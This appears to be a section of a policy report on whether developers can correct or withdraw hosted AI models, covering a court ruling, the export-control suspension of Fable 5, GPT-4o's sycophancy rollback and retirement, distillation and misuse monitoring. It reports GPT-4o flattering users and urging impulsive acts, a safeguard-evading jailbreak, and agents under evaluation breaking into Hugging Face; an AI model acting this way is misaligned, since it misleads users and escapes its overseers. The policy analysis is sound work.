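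The appeals case depended on the meaning of "supply chain risk" in a 2018 procurement law, which mentions sabotage, malicious functions and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this covered only hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include controlling something with skill. The judges looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case and is critical of the ruling.

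Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She objected that under the majority's definition, a supplier is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

The ruling is a problem for structured access because a developer's continuing control over its model can count as a security risk to the customer. Shevlane recommends that control as a safeguard, as do O'Brien and colleagues. Even a contract clause that allows emergency corrections might count against a supplier if the department thought it too broad. But the ruling concerns government purchasing, and the judges deferred to the department on national security. The disputed terms also limited what the customer could do with a working model, so a court might take a different view of a shutdown in response to a dangerous fault.

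Like the hospital, the department does not want to depend on a supplier's judgement at a critical moment, but the department has the power to punish a supplier that keeps control. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

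Anthropic filed that request with the full appeals court on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

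## Whether gated access keeps correction possible

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three months after the Department of War punished Anthropic for keeping control over its models, another part of the US government ordered the company to use that control to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The export control directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

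Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so most of what is public comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking-related use, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. It disagreed that such a finding justified "recalling a commercial model" deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet rule out jailbreaks,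 so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor, but it later gave evidence that others could check. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. The government's best defence is that it did not know this on 12 June. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, and a gap that appeared within three days might have been the first of several. These reasons justify a short suspension better than one of 18 days.

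The shutdown was fast but imprecise. The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Hosting lets a developer close accounts but not identify the people using them. To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have needed to collect identity documents from its customers in advance, which would have reduced their privacy.

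Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every way their software called it. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check internal tools, automated agents and systems that switch to the newest model by default. The firm also warned that an outside supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model until its customer intervened. Most businesses could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available.

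Access came back in steps. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to follow on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many of the earlier Mythos partners were still waiting for access. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help work out standards for later models.

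Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies them. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how well the classifier would block a new one.

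The fix probably didn't require a shutdown, since a developer can add a classifier while the model keeps running. Anthropic could have responded to the report with one of the narrower corrections that O'Brien and colleagues list. The withdrawal gave the government time to examine the evidence and some leverage over the terms of the model's return.

### Whether users accept a correction

Anthropic's customers had three days to get used to Fable 5. Users of GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT, had far longer. OpenAI rolled back one update to GPT-4o and removed the model from ChatGPT twice, and it gave way to users' protests only once.

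On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

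OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks missed the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, which is a small staged release, and they liked it. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. A larger trial might not have helped, because people rarely report a fault they enjoy.

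On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and unexpectedly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day (Simon Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

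OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in 15 days, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Out of 500 million people, that would be 500,000. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat during a live podcast with Altman, Fortune (2026) reported, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. Business customers kept the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

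Other companies' software could still reach GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says the model will leave the API on 14 January 2027. Some users want to make removal impossible. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article on their campaign, describes a 7 October proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive. If OpenAI agreed, it could no longer correct or withdraw the model.

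In April, users had the new version for a few days before the rollback restored one they already knew. In August, they lost a model they had used for up to 15 months. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' worry that corrections become harder as people come to depend on a model. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to make way for a newer product, not because of a dangerous fault. Users might have accepted the loss more readily if OpenAI had given a safety reason, or they might not have believed it.

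OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model from the API, but allows a faster timeline if safety or compliance concerns require it. According to the page, developers may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. This is reasonable for an ordinary retirement, but in a recall OpenAI would have to end those private arrangements too.

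### Copies that a withdrawal does not reach

Even when users accept a withdrawal, it affects only the copies that the developer and its partners control. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began. The leak did little damage to the developer's plans because the developer already intended to publish the weights, and soon did. But a developer that relies on hosting to be able to recall a model would permanently lose that ability if the weights leaked. Every employee, partner or cloud provider with access to the files adds to that risk.

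Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, doesn't require the other model's files. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were distilling their models, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The table lists Anthropic's accusations, drawn from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Lawfare article, and a Reuters story that Internazionale published as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals should not be added together.

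| Period | Companies accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | more than 25,000 |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | more than 3,500 |

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so these customers should not have had access. They bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts, and whenever Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic.

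Speed matters most for recall because withdrawing a model cannot take back answers that a rival has already saved. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, the three days Fable 5 was public in June would have been enough for about 9 million exchanges, more than half of the total that Anthropic reported in February. Fable 5's classifiers pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, which should reduce how much a rival could collect.

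A distilled model copies only part of the original's ability, and Anthropic thinks the copy is unlikely to keep the safeguards. Anthropic has a stake in this dispute because it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. But the US government has backed the general charge in an 8 September advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Copying clearly happens on a large scale, but it is unclear how much of a withdrawn model's ability would survive in the copies.

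Rivals can also reach the same ability through their own research. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best hosted ones. If a developer withdraws a model because of what it can do, the public is protected for roughly those months, counted from the model's release rather than its withdrawal. The gap varies by task. There was no gap for the finding that led to the June directive, because Kimi K2.7 could already do the same. The leading hosted models were still well ahead of Kimi K3 in July at building the most severe kind of attack.

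A delay of a few months can be useful if defenders use it to repair software, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. It is much less useful when the fault lies in a model's behaviour. With GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, a rival reproducing the fault was not a concern, and the rollback solved the problem for everyone using ChatGPT.

### Harm before the withdrawal

Withdrawing a model stops further use, but an attacker keeps any data already stolen and no longer needs the model after publishing a working exploit. Milder faults can also have effects that a withdrawal cannot reverse. By restoring the earlier GPT-4o, OpenAI could not undo whatever people had done with the sycophantic version's encouragement.

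How much harm a fault causes before it is corrected depends on how long the developer takes to notice it, decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose that criminals use a jailbreak for ten successful attacks a day. The developer notices after 20 days, takes two more to decide and needs one to shut the model down. By then there have been 230 attacks. An instant shutdown would have prevented only ten. If the developer had noticed after five days, there would have been 80. Hosting the model makes shutdown quick, but the larger benefit is that the developer can monitor how the model is used.

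Anthropic's monitoring has caught serious misuse. In mid-September 2025 the company detected and then disrupted an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). But detection often comes late. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a state spy, several criminals and a politically motivated hacker who each kept up campaigns against more than one victim. The hacker used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Vetting customers would not have stopped the hacker, because the requests appeared to come from a customer who had already been vetted.

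Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. Once it learns of a jailbreak, it can also search the data for earlier uses, find the accounts responsible and perhaps warn the victims. But if a jailbreak comes to light 45 days after its first use, the records of the first 15 days may no longer exist.

Keeping customer data longer would let developers catch more problems, but Anthropic says that even 30 days is a real drawback for customers, who may be sending it medical files or trade secrets. Those who object most strongly can move to an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer will see a fault or an attack.

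Controls on customer access address misuse by customers. They did not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because those agents belonged to OpenAI and were undergoing evaluation.

### Whether the law should require withdrawal

A law requiring developers to withdraw hosted models may seem unnecessary if they can already do so at will. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days, without being ordered to, because the fault embarrassed the company and it wanted to serve its users well. A developer also knows its model better than a regulator does and can choose a narrower remedy.

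A legal duty also needs a trigger, which is hard to write well. Every current model has some jailbreak, so a duty to withdraw any model with a known jailbreak would cover all of them. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Until there is a tested scale, a court or an official would have to guess how severe a jailbreak is.

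A badly designed duty to withdraw flawed models could even make faults harder to find. If a company must withdraw its best product whenever its staff confirm a serious flaw, it has a reason to look less hard or to avoid writing down what it finds. It might also resist outside researchers more if their reports could force a withdrawal.

However, a company that can withdraw a model may not choose to, and the history of GPT-4o also supports this argument. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April update, but the company overrode them because users liked it. In August, users' protests brought back a model that the company had decided to retire. When a fault makes a product more attractive, customers resist the correction, which adds to the commercial reasons for delay that O'Brien and colleagues describe. A duty that bound all developers equally would at least keep the cautious ones from losing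 business to the rest.

The June withdrawal is a further argument for legislation. Without a specific law, officials still intervened by using export controls, and they did so without explaining their reasons in the letter or applying a published standard. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Like the EU's recall provision, this would be a power for the government and not quite a duty on the developer. But a clear duty would need similar rules about evidence, which would protect developers from arbitrary orders and the public from reluctant developers.

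The objections about triggers and incentives are serious, but they apply mainly to a duty whose only remedy is drastic. A law could require a developer to investigate a credible report within a fixed time and use the mildest correction that works, withdrawing the model only in severe cases. It could also penalise concealment more heavily than the fault itself, so that companies still have a reason to look for faults. Anthropic already proposes to start emergency measures at once for the most severe jailbreaks, but it would score the severity of jailbreaks in its own product.

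Hosting a model allows its developer to comply with a legal duty to disable it, which strengthens the case for imposing that duty. A developer that has published its model's weights could not comply with an order to disable every copy, however severe the penalty. For open-weight models, the law would have to impose its requirements on the developer before release.
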